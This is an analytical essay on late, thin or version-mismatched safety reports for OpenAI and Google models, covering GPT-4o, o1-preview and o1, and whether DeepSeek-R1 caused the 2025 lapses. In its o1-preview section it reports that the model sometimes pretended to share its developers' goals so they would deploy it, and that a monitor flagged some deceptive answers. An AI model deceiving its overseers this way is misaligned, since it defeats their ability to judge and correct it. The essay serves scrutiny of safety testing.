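# AI safety documentation lapses before DeepSeek-R1, and what they say about the causes of those in 2025

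## Safety reports, the promises behind them, and the question of cause

A system card (OpenAI's term) or model card (Google's) is the report that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the safety tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. In early 2025 both companies released powerful models with reports that were late, thin or missing. Similar lapses had already happened in 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Many observers blamed the 2025 lapses on the race that R1 set off, which is plausible, but the race may explain less than it seems to because the earlier lapses happened without it.

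### What the reports contain and who reads them

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the model card, which predates today's chatbots, as a standard document that would let people compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual measures of performance. The card's intended readers included developers, prospective users, and policy makers and regulators who needed to know what to ask about a model. The system card has a broader scope. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising it, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain from data to model to finished product, so a document about the model alone misses part of that risk. Among the largest developers, the two kinds of document now overlap heavily.

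*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the reports for several leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5 report covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations, along with biological risk, cybersecurity, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Google's Gemini 3 report covers training data and architecture as well as safety tests. Regulators rely on such reports, as do hospitals, schools and public agencies that have no other way to assess a model's risks. Independent researchers also read them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic’s system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found transparency and reproducibility problems in that card and similar problems in cards from OpenAI and Google.

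Even a full report can be hard to use. Developers often test different things, and when they report the same benchmark, they may run different versions of it or give their models different tools, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom complained in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026).

### Why timing and version matter

A safety report published with a model can help a hospital decide whether to adopt it, or let an outside researcher object before millions of people use it. A report published six weeks later is much less useful. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared AI models to cars and planes, which nobody would rush to market and check for safety afterwards.

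A late report does not prove that the testing was late, though. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a spokesperson said the company had tested it before release, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it or judge whether the tests were any good.

The version tested matters because a model keeps changing until shortly before launch. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside testers usually work on these because the final model does not exist yet when they start. For GPT-5, the evaluation organisation METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives these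 dates and also lists an eight-day assessment of two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

So there is a trade-off between publishing a safety report promptly and making it accurate. If testing has to finish before launch, some of it will probably be done on a model slightly different from the released one. How much this matters depends on what the developer changed after the tests, since extra training can make a model more capable or weaken a safeguard that worked during testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an easy remedy, which is to state whether the results came from a version other than the released one and to give a timeline from test to publication.

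### What the companies had promised by the end of 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. Under the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as a company could responsibly disclose them. It should also include serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

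Which models are "within scope" depends on the version of the commitments. The July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models then at that frontier. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 would not be covered. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. OpenAI and Google had signed the July version, so it is debatable which wording applies to them.

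The third definition came from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 companies, including OpenAI and Google. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equals the most advanced ones is covered.

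Suppose a single score could measure how powerful a model is, and the best model in the industry scores 80.

| The company's best model so far | Its new model | July 2023 wording | September 2023 wording | Seoul wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | outside | inside | outside |
| 60 | 80 | outside | inside | inside |
| 80 | 80, but cheaper to run | outside | outside | inside |
| 80 | 90 | inside | inside | inside |

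No such score exists. Models lead on some tests and trail on others, and neither text explains how to judge "overall" power. The White House text also doesn't define "significant" or "public release", which matters when a company offers the public something it calls a preview or an experiment.

The Seoul commitments are wider in scope than the July text but less demanding. The signatories reaffirmed public reporting of capabilities and limitations as a current best practice and promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risk. They made an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They did not promise a separate report for each release. Nolan and Kahn note that Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 with a similar clause on public reporting.

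Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a model's report. The White House preamble comes closest, because it includes publishing test results in the duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public. A company that published a month after launch could still claim to have met the literal terms of the sixth commitment.

Rules setting deadlines for safety reports took effect only after the releases of 2024 and early 2025. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they make a new model available to a third party. The requirement also covers substantially modified versions of existing models (Mayer Brown, 2025). In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before placing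 a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving out of its system cards the risk ratings that OpenAI's own published policy calls for. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it is "confident" in its compliance.

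In 2024 nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues name this lack of monitoring as the commitments' key design flaw. They later scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public evidence up to 31 December 2024, twenty days before R1. The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Google third with 76.7%, though OpenAI lost two of the seven points for public reporting, on limitations and on appropriate uses. These are respectable scores for the two companies at issue, but they do not establish that reporting was in good order before R1. A company could score well and still have a poor record on timing, because the scoring looked at whether a document existed for its flagship model by the end of the year. It did not record when the document came out or cover the company's other models.

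### Four kinds of lapse

A documentation lapse is a public release whose safety report is missing, late, very thin, or based on a version other than the one released.

A report is missing if the developer has not published it by the date of the count. The finding should include that date, because developers often publish missing reports later.

The measure for late reports is the documentation lag, which is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and the publication of its safety report. The count starts at first access, whatever the developer calls the release. Google, for instance, uses "experimental" for models that are open to the public but not yet declared generally available. Counting only from general availability would eliminate some long lags.

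The thinness of a report is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts pages. In one 17-page model card, it found two pages on safety evaluations, eight on severe risks and half a page on external testing. In another company's 22-page technical report, it found nothing on safety evaluations. Padding can raise a page count, so it also helps to check whether whole subjects, such as dangerous capabilities or outside testing, are missing.

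The easiest lapse to overlook is a report on the wrong version of a model, since the report may be long and published on time. A few results from a near-final checkpoint matter little if they are clearly labelled. But a report whose main results describe a noticeably weaker model, with no warning to the reader, can mislead more than no report at all.

One release can have several of these faults at once, and a lapse in this sense is not necessarily a broken promise. Because of the scope clauses and the missing deadline, a company could publish a report very late, or publish none for a model that only matched the best, without clearly breaching anything it had signed.

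### DeepSeek's three releases

On 20 November 2024, before it drew wide attention in January 2025, DeepSeek, an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, opened a model called R1-Lite-Preview to users of its chat website. It was a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. Users could send it 50 messages a day. Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* noted at the time that DeepSeek had not shared a model card.

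V3, a large general-purpose model, followed in December. DeepSeek put its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let others run it, online before publishing any announcement or model card, as Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. DeepSeek (2024) formally announced the model on 26 December.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1 itself, claiming performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". It published a technical report and licensed the weights for free commercial use. R1 was larger than the November preview, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

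DeepSeek was not among the 16 companies that signed at Seoul, and Chinese developers still rarely publish safety reports. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested more in private. Still, an American company worried about DeepSeek faced a rival that probably spent little time on safety reports before a launch.

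### The question

These dates divide the record into three periods. A lapse before 20 November 2024 cannot have been a response to R1 or its preview, but a lapse after 20 January 2025 may have been. Lapses in the two months between are harder to interpret because R1 was not yet public, but anyone at OpenAI or Google who followed the field could see that DeepSeek had come close to o1-preview. Those lapses count against the claim that R1's release started the problem, but less clearly against a looser claim about pressure from DeepSeek.

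R1 cannot explain all the lapses if they were as common and as serious before its release as after it. If they became more common or more serious afterwards, R1 is only one possible cause. A new US administration, less inclined to regulate AI, took office on the day R1 was released. American companies were also competing with one another, and careful documentation had always taken staff time that a company in a hurry would rather spend elsewhere.

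Growth in lapses is also hard to establish. A company that doubles its releases and neglects the same share of them will have twice as many lapses without being any more careless, so the share matters as well as the count. A rise that had already begun during 2024 might have continued into 2025 even without DeepSeek. And because the two main companies each had only a handful of major releases, one badly handled launch can change the results substantially. The details of each case therefore matter more here than any total.

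## GPT-4o and other lapses up to September 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, its new flagship model, on 13 May 2024 and published the system card 87 days later, on 8 August. The launch came more than six months before DeepSeek's R1 preview, so R1 cannot have caused this lapse.

### What the public learned on launch day

*Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, has a short passage on safety. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. The policy then covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and could deploy it only if no rating exceeded medium with safeguards in place.

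OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "does not score above Medium risk" in any of the categories it evaluated. The company had tested versions with and without safety training, and had used special prompts and extra training to bring out what the model could do. More than 70 outside experts had also tried to make it misbehave. OpenAI referred readers to a "forthcoming system card" for further details.

The passage gave outsiders no test results to support its conclusion, and "not above medium" could mean four low ratings, four medium ones or any mixture. The page now has a scorecard that rates persuasion medium and the other three categories low. It is labelled "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the launch, which suggests that OpenAI already had the ratings when it released the model. But archived copies of the page from 13 May and 24 July have no scorecard. It first appears in a copy from 26 July,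 with only the overall rating. The Preparedness Framework had promised a public rating for each category, so the scorecard was incomplete as well as more than ten weeks late.

### A week of tests

The Washington Post reported on 12 July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its severe-risk tests of GPT-4o into a single week. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. The Sun Journal carried the Post's article in full, and a letter to OpenAI from US Senator Chuck Grassley gives its date.

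OpenAI did not dispute that the testing took a week. A member of its preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". He said that in April, expecting a tight schedule, he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He also said the team held dry runs in the weeks before and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

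The fallback plan is the best part of this defence, because it meant that a bad result need not have cancelled the launch, which removes one reason for ignoring it. But the plan would have helped only if the testers could recognise a bad result in time. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to analyse them. According to the Post, employees mostly expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new testing policy as an afterthought on its first big chance to apply it.

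Fortune (2024) later reported that the testing took nine days, also citing anonymous sources. The small difference between the two figures hardly matters.

A more serious allegation is that the hurried tests missed a problem. According to a Wall Street Journal report from September 2024, summarised by the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI found only after the launch that GPT-4o was more persuasive than the company's internal standards allowed. This is hard to reconcile with the system card, which rated persuasion as borderline medium, within the limit for deployment. OpenAI may have revised the worrying result before August, or the Journal's sources may have meant a different standard. If the report is right, the week of testing was too short to support the assurance OpenAI gave on launch day.

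The Post's report also drew political attention. Five US senators, including Brian Schatz, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask about its safety practices, and their letter cited the hurried tests, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, and Bloomberg (2024) reported that he assured them of "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". OpenAI published the system card eight days later. It had promised a card in May, and the outside testing that the card describes had continued until late June, so the timing doesn't show that the senators forced its release.

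GPT-4o had both short safety testing and a late system card. Only the late card was a documentation lapse, since a company can test for a week and still describe that testing fully on launch day. But the late card made the short testing harder to judge. From the Post's report on 12 July until the card came out nearly four weeks later, anyone who wanted to know whether a week had been enough had to weigh one set of anonymous sources against another.

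### The card in August

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is substantial. It outlines the training data and describes the work of more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages. It also reports awkward findings, including that the model had, in rare cases, imitated the voice of the person talking to it without being asked. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation when this happens. The card's severe-risk ratings match those in the scorecard on the launch page, so the card confirmed what OpenAI had claimed in May.

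The strongest excuse for the delay is that OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages. On 13 May it released text and image input with text output, but held back the new voice features for further safety work. The card focuses on voice. Outside testing ran from early March to late June, about six weeks past the launch, and in its last phase 65 testers used the voice feature in OpenAI's iPhone app. A card published on launch day could not have included that work. Only a limited group of users had the voice features by August, so the documentation for voice was more or less on time.

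That does not excuse the delay for text and images. Free ChatGPT users began to get GPT-4o on 13 May, and developers could build products on it from the same day. OpenAI could have published what it knew about text and images then and added a voice section in August. It had already published system cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

OpenAI could not easily argue that GPT-4o fell outside its promises, because it treated the model as covered. It wrote on the launch page that it had evaluated GPT-4o in line with its voluntary commitments, and in the system card that publishing the card was consistent with them. OpenAI thus accepted that it owed the public a report. It could have claimed an exemption on a strict reading of the July 2023 White House commitments, which cover only models beyond the industry's frontier. OpenAI had described GPT-4o as matching its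 predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, with gains in other languages, vision and audio. The Seoul commitments, which might also have applied, came eight days after the launch.

### METR and o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, and the smaller o1-mini. The documentation was much better this time. The system card (OpenAI, 2024) is dated 12 September and appears to have come out with the models. METR dates its own report on o1-preview the same day. Its report on GPT-4o had come out on 7 August, 86 days after that model's launch.

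OpenAI was frank about weaknesses in the o1-preview card. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning flagged about 0.8% of roughly 100,000 answers as deceptive, mostly for inventing facts or references. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their overseers, found that o1-preview sometimes pretended during a test to share its developers' goals so that they would deploy it. OpenAI rated both models medium risk overall, including for biological threats, where it had rated GPT-4o low. A company trying to hide bad news would not have published this at launch, and the card is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI's reporting simply got worse throughout 2024.

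The weak point was the time that outside testers had. METR was testing for autonomous capabilities, meaning how well a model can carry out long tasks on a computer without help. Its access to the models ended on 9 September. Commentators at the time put that access at about ten days, but the dates in the card show that it depended on the model:

| Model | METR received it | Days until testing ended |
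|---|---|---|
| Early version of o1-preview | 26 August | 14 |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 12 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 6 |

At the end, METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities" of the models, meaning it could not rule out that they were capable of considerably more than they had done in its tests.

Short access tends to produce this result because testers need time to find and fix problems in their own setup. A language model only produces text, so to test it on a long task, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer, shows it the results and prompts it for the next step. Completing the task shows that the model can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be beyond the model or the scaffold may be at fault. The model might, for example, have misused a tool that it could handle with clearer instructions.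 Finding and fixing such problems is called elicitation, and it is slow because testers have to run the tests, read the failures, change the setup and run the tests again.

METR's evaluation of GPT-4o suggests how much can depend on this work. METR examined 152 failed runs and judged that 68 (45%) reflected real limits of the model. Another 78 (51%) looked fixable through general improvements to the scaffold or the training, and the rest seemed to need task-specific fixes. METR then took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to that point in each, and had the model try again until it avoided the mistake. Four of the ten then succeeded.

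Suppose that a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and that its 60 failures divide in the same way, so that about 31 look fixable. If four in ten of those turn into successes, as in METR's small experiment, the score rises to about 52. If all of them do, it rises to 71. The ten runs in the experiment all involved one kind of mistake that METR had picked as easy to fix, so 52 is not a reliable forecast. Testers have to narrow gaps like the one between 40 and 71 before they can estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities.

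METR ran out of time to test o1-preview while changes to the scaffold were still raising its score, so it could not set a ceiling on the model's abilities. On a basic scaffold, the model did worse than the best public models. After slight changes, such as letting the agent choose among several options at each step, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks. METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining failures came from fundamental limitations. Reasoning models were also new, and scaffolds designed for older models did not suit them well.

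A few more weeks of access would have helped, though perhaps not enough. In its GPT-4o report, published nearly three months after that model's launch, METR also described its elicitation as limited and thought that better scaffolding might fix many of the agent's mistakes. Staff time and the state of the methods also limit an evaluation. Still, OpenAI controlled the access period, and it gave METR six days with the model whose abilities were most in question. OpenAI rated o1-preview low risk for autonomy in the card and had its own tests to support that rating, but the outside evidence was too incomplete to confirm it.

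OpenAI disclosed in the card that it ran the severe-risk tests on a near-final version of o1-preview, and that the final model showed "slight further improvements" on several of them. The improvement was more than slight on the hacking tests. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model had twelve attempts at each.

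| Level of challenge | Near-final version solved | Final version solved |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 0% |
| Professional | 2.5% | 7.3% |

The professional score almost tripled, from a very low base. OpenAI called this a "nontrivial uplift" in the detailed section and still rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, which seems reasonable for a model that failed more than nine in ten professional challenges. This was strictly a documentation lapse, but a mild one, because the card gives both sets of figures and a careful reader can compare them. The figures show how much a model can change between its last full tests and its release, which became a more serious issue with the card for the full o1 model that December.

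### Why OpenAI was in a hurry

Accounts of the GPT-4o launch present Google as the rival. OpenAI presented the model on a Monday, and Google's annual developer conference, I/O, opened the next day. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, wrote that morning that OpenAI might have managed to "steal some thunder" from the conference. Their comment describes an effect. Fortune (2024) reported a motive on 1 October, saying that OpenAI had timed the demonstration to upstage Google.

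If OpenAI timed the launch to come a day before a rival's conference, that would explain the shortened tests. A two-week delay would have lost the benefit of going first, so if the final model arrived late from training, testers would have had less time. The Post's sources described a fixed date set by company leaders, which fits this explanation, but they did not name a competitor as the reason for the date.

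The same Fortune article reported that pressure to ship both GPT-4o and o1 had strained the safety teams. According to its headline, staff had "grumbled" that OpenAI released o1 prematurely. This complaint is about the model's readiness, and a model released too early can still have a complete system card. But it does suggest that the promise of more time OpenAI made after GPT-4o had not relieved the pressure by September.

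Another explanation is financial. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) described OpenAI changing from a nonprofit laboratory into a product business that wanted to attract and please investors. Such a company has reason to release products quickly even if no rival is about to overtake it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because investors reward a company for staying ahead of Google.

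Some evidence suggests that the haste predates GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast interview quoted by the Post that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He is one former employee, and he does not name a particular release in the quoted remarks, so they cannot add a case to the record of lapses before R1. But he left three months before the GPT-4o launch, and his description sounds much like the Post's sources' accounts of that launch.

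Competition with Google explains the week of testing better than it explains the 87-day wait for the system card. OpenAI already had its press coverage by the evening of 13 May, and publishing the text and image results in June would not have weakened its position against Google. The continuing work on voice probably accounts for part of the wait. The most likely reason for the rest is that the people who could write the card had other work to do, and nothing OpenAI had signed set a deadline for finishing it.

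## The o1 system card and the version it tested

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, along with an updated system card. The card was detailed, but OpenAI had run its severe-risk tests on an earlier checkpoint of the model. It had done much the same with o1-preview in September, though that time it also reported the final model's scores. In December, critics learned about the checkpoint from an employee's social media posts.

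### A new model that scored below its preview

The dispute began on release day, when Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that o1 was "worse than the o1 preview in many ways" on OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had made the model cheaper to run, either by giving it less time to reason or by storing its weights at too low a precision. According to Transformer, many people were discussing the low scores by the next day.

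*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes another explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon wrote that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and that the released model "should be better than the checkpoint" behind the machine-learning engineering scores. In a second thread, roon said that the severe-risk tests under the Preparedness Framework had also used an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the real o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

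Another user called this hard to believe and impossible to verify, and asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that progress had become so fast that OpenAI had to write more cards than before. Roon added that the severe-risk tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, so they did not need to show the model at its best.

Posts by one employee are not a company statement, and roon's "should be" suggests some guesswork. Roon also admitted not knowing why OpenAI had explained the matter so badly. On the morning of 11 December, Zvi sent OpenAI a draft of his article and asked which parts of the card described the released model. He had no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December. That is not a long wait, but the people who ran the tests could have answered in a few lines. Roon's account of the checkpoint is still probably right,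 because outside testers confirmed that they too had received earlier versions.

### Zvi's criticism and METR's correction

Zvi learned about the checkpoint only after drafting a long review of the card, and he had to rewrite the review. In the draft he refused to believe the model autonomy results, which showed o1 doing little or no better than o1-preview, because the released model was plainly stronger in use. His mistake is decent evidence that the labelling was unclear, since he is a specialist who went through the card section by section and still thought the scores were for the released model.

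He mainly objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under o1's name, on the day it launched o1, in a document meant to show whether o1 was safe to launch. He also thought that OpenAI had elicited too little of even the weaker checkpoint's capabilities, and that nobody could tell whether any of the results applied to o1 pro, the enhanced version that OpenAI sold to subscribers for $200 a month.

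It was also unclear how many tests the problem affected. Zvi found that the version labelled o1 did substantially worse than o1-preview on StrongReject, a set of known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. He assumed that this result also came from the earlier checkpoint, but roon had mentioned only the severe-risk tests and some benchmarks. If OpenAI ran StrongReject on the released model, o1 was easier to trick than o1-preview; otherwise, the released model's resistance was unknown. A business deciding whether to move from o1-preview to o1 would have wanted to know which model was tested.

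Zvi had assumed from METR's strong results that it had tested the final o1, but a METR researcher pointed out in reply to his article that OpenAI had given METR an earlier checkpoint and had disclosed this in the card. Zvi had missed at least one statement about versions, which weakens his charge of mislabelling. Still, Patel and Zvi both read the scores from OpenAI's own severe-risk tests without seeing whatever notice OpenAI gave about those tests.

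The correction also makes roon's explanation look incomplete. METR found that the checkpoint it tested did about as well as people who had two hours for each task, which Zvi put at double the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's own autonomy tests showed almost no progress over o1-preview. If METR and OpenAI both tested earlier checkpoints, the weaknesses of those checkpoints cannot easily explain the whole difference. The comparison is rough, because the two used different tasks and perhaps different checkpoints, but it gives some support to Zvi's suspicion that OpenAI's tests missed much of the model's ability.

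### How much a test can miss

METR thought its own result was probably too low as well. In the summary that OpenAI printed in the card, METR declined to treat the two-hour figure as a good upper bound. Its early work on the scaffold had already raised the score significantly, and it did not know what format OpenAI had used to train the model to call tools. The model had also succeeded at a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model complete. METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were likely spurious, meaning they came from things like misusing a tool and did not show a limit of the model's ability.

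Zvi took the 70% to mean that a big improvement was near. The METR researcher partly agreed, but warned that METR defined "spurious" broadly and that many of the problems would take more than a small change to fix. The researcher estimated that in experiments with earlier models, a small amount of effort had fixed about half of such problems.

These two figures can be applied to the same invented model as before, which completes 40 of 100 tasks and fails 60.

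| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Failures | 60 |
| Likely spurious (70% of failures) | 42 |
| Easily fixed (half of the spurious failures) | 21 |
| Highest score after the easy fixes | 61 |

The score would reach 61 only if every repaired attempt went on to succeed. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model can recover from one mistake and then make another. The estimate of one half also comes from older models and may not hold for o1. Even so, the gap between 40 and 61 is large enough to change the assessment of a model.

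This gap is different from the one between a checkpoint and the finished model, though the two probably overlap. If OpenAI's last round of training taught o1 to use tools properly, it would have removed some of the failures that METR could have fixed with a better scaffold, so adding the two gaps together would count those failures twice. Without results from the final model, nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much the gaps overlapped.

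METR published its fuller report on o1 on 31 January 2025, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*. This was 57 days after the launch, whereas its report on o1-preview had come out on launch day the previous September. The delay was METR's and not a lapse by OpenAI, but it left the public with only the short version in the system card during that time.

### The American and British tests

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, had also tested o1 before its release. Zvi hoped they had tested the released version, and wrote that it would be "very bad" if they had not. On 18 December the institutes published their results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They had tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one.

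They compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the best score among those models.

| Test | Early o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking challenges, non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking challenges, apprentice level | 36% | 46% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 57% | 58% |
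| US machine-learning improvement tasks | 48% | 49% |

Each model had ten attempts at each hacking challenge, and the institutes counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The other rows are averages over single attempts.

In the US tests, early o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges and the best comparison models solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the standard error at about eight percentage points in their technical report, so the difference in totals alone could be due to chance. Stronger evidence of a lead is that early o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, though that challenge had taken the fastest human team in the original competition 42 minutes.

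In the British tests, early o1 trailed. The UK institute defined apprentice level as the skill of someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. It had only 13 challenges at that level, so the ten-point gap comes to little more than one challenge, and the institute treated it as within the margin of error. (The technical report's overview gives both models 46% here, but its detailed results and the published summary give o1 36%.)

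The most useful finding for the checkpoint dispute is that the early version handled tools badly. Like METR, the institutes ran the model in a scaffold. If the model writes a command in the wrong format, the scaffold may fail to carry it out, and the model loses a step even if its plan was good. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so they made further changes and ran everything again.

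Results on individual British tasks suggest that the faults still mattered. In one task, the agent has to get answers from tools that may be faulty and work around any faults. Early o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. The institute ran 10,000 attempts across the tested models' task set, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. But early o1 did better on fairly hard questions that require web browsing and reasoning, scoring 44% to o1-preview's 33%.

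Allowing repeated attempts also removed early o1's deficit. Across 14 kinds of short task, early o1 succeeded in 55% of single attempts on average, and o1-preview in 60%. When the institute counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, early o1 led by 84% to 80%. Both differences are within the margin of error. But a capable model that often makes mistakes with its tools would be expected to show this pattern, which also fits roon's remark that the checkpoint followed instructions poorly. The pattern does not prove that the released model was better, because the institutes did not publish results from the same tests on that version.

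US AISI and UK AISI explained all this before giving any results. They wrote that a version better suited to tool use might score higher, and that they made "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". The UK institute added that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of the model's hacking abilities. Readers of their report know which model the results describe, whereas Zvi did not know this after first reading OpenAI's card.

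### Was the checkpoint nearly the same model?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that a former OpenAI technical employee considered it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still developing. OpenAI defended the practice by saying that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

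That reply is hard to reconcile with roon's explanation of the o1 scores. If the tested checkpoint explains why the card showed o1 below o1-preview, it differed from the released model enough to change whether o1 outscored o1-preview, so the two versions were not nearly identical.

Both statements could be true if the last stage of training changed little of what o1 knew but made it better at following instructions and using tools. The checkpoint would then have been a fair substitute in question-answering tests but a poor one in tests of hacking or autonomy, where a model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of such tasks, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. At 98% per step, it will finish about 67%. The two models differ little on single steps, but the second finishes almost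 twice as many tasks. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the effect is usually smaller.

Scores on question-and-answer tests can also change late in training. In September, OpenAI reported that the near-final version of o1-preview scored 74.5% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills, and the final version scored 81%. Human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%, so the model went from slightly below the experts to slightly above them. OpenAI therefore knew from its own figures, three months before the o1 launch, that testing a near-final version could underestimate the final model's abilities in biology as well as in hacking.

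### Tests that only have to rule out danger

Roon also argued that the severe-risk tests did not need exact scores, which is partly right. These tests check whether a model falls below some danger threshold, so an approximate score is enough if it is far enough below, whereas a company advertising a model wants precise figures for the product it sells.

But then the approximation should overestimate the final model's capabilities rather than underestimate them. A dangerous result from a weaker checkpoint would be a good reason to worry about the final model, but a reassuring result is much weaker evidence of safety, because the final model can do more. An outdated score is therefore a bigger problem in a safety test than in an advertisement, where it only undersells the product.

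OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the card. In a passage that Zvi quotes, the company described its results as "a lower bound for potential risks", since better prompts, further training or longer use might reveal more risks. Zvi answered that a decision about safety needs an upper bound. The METR researcher agreed, but pointed out that nobody can try every approach that might make a model succeed.

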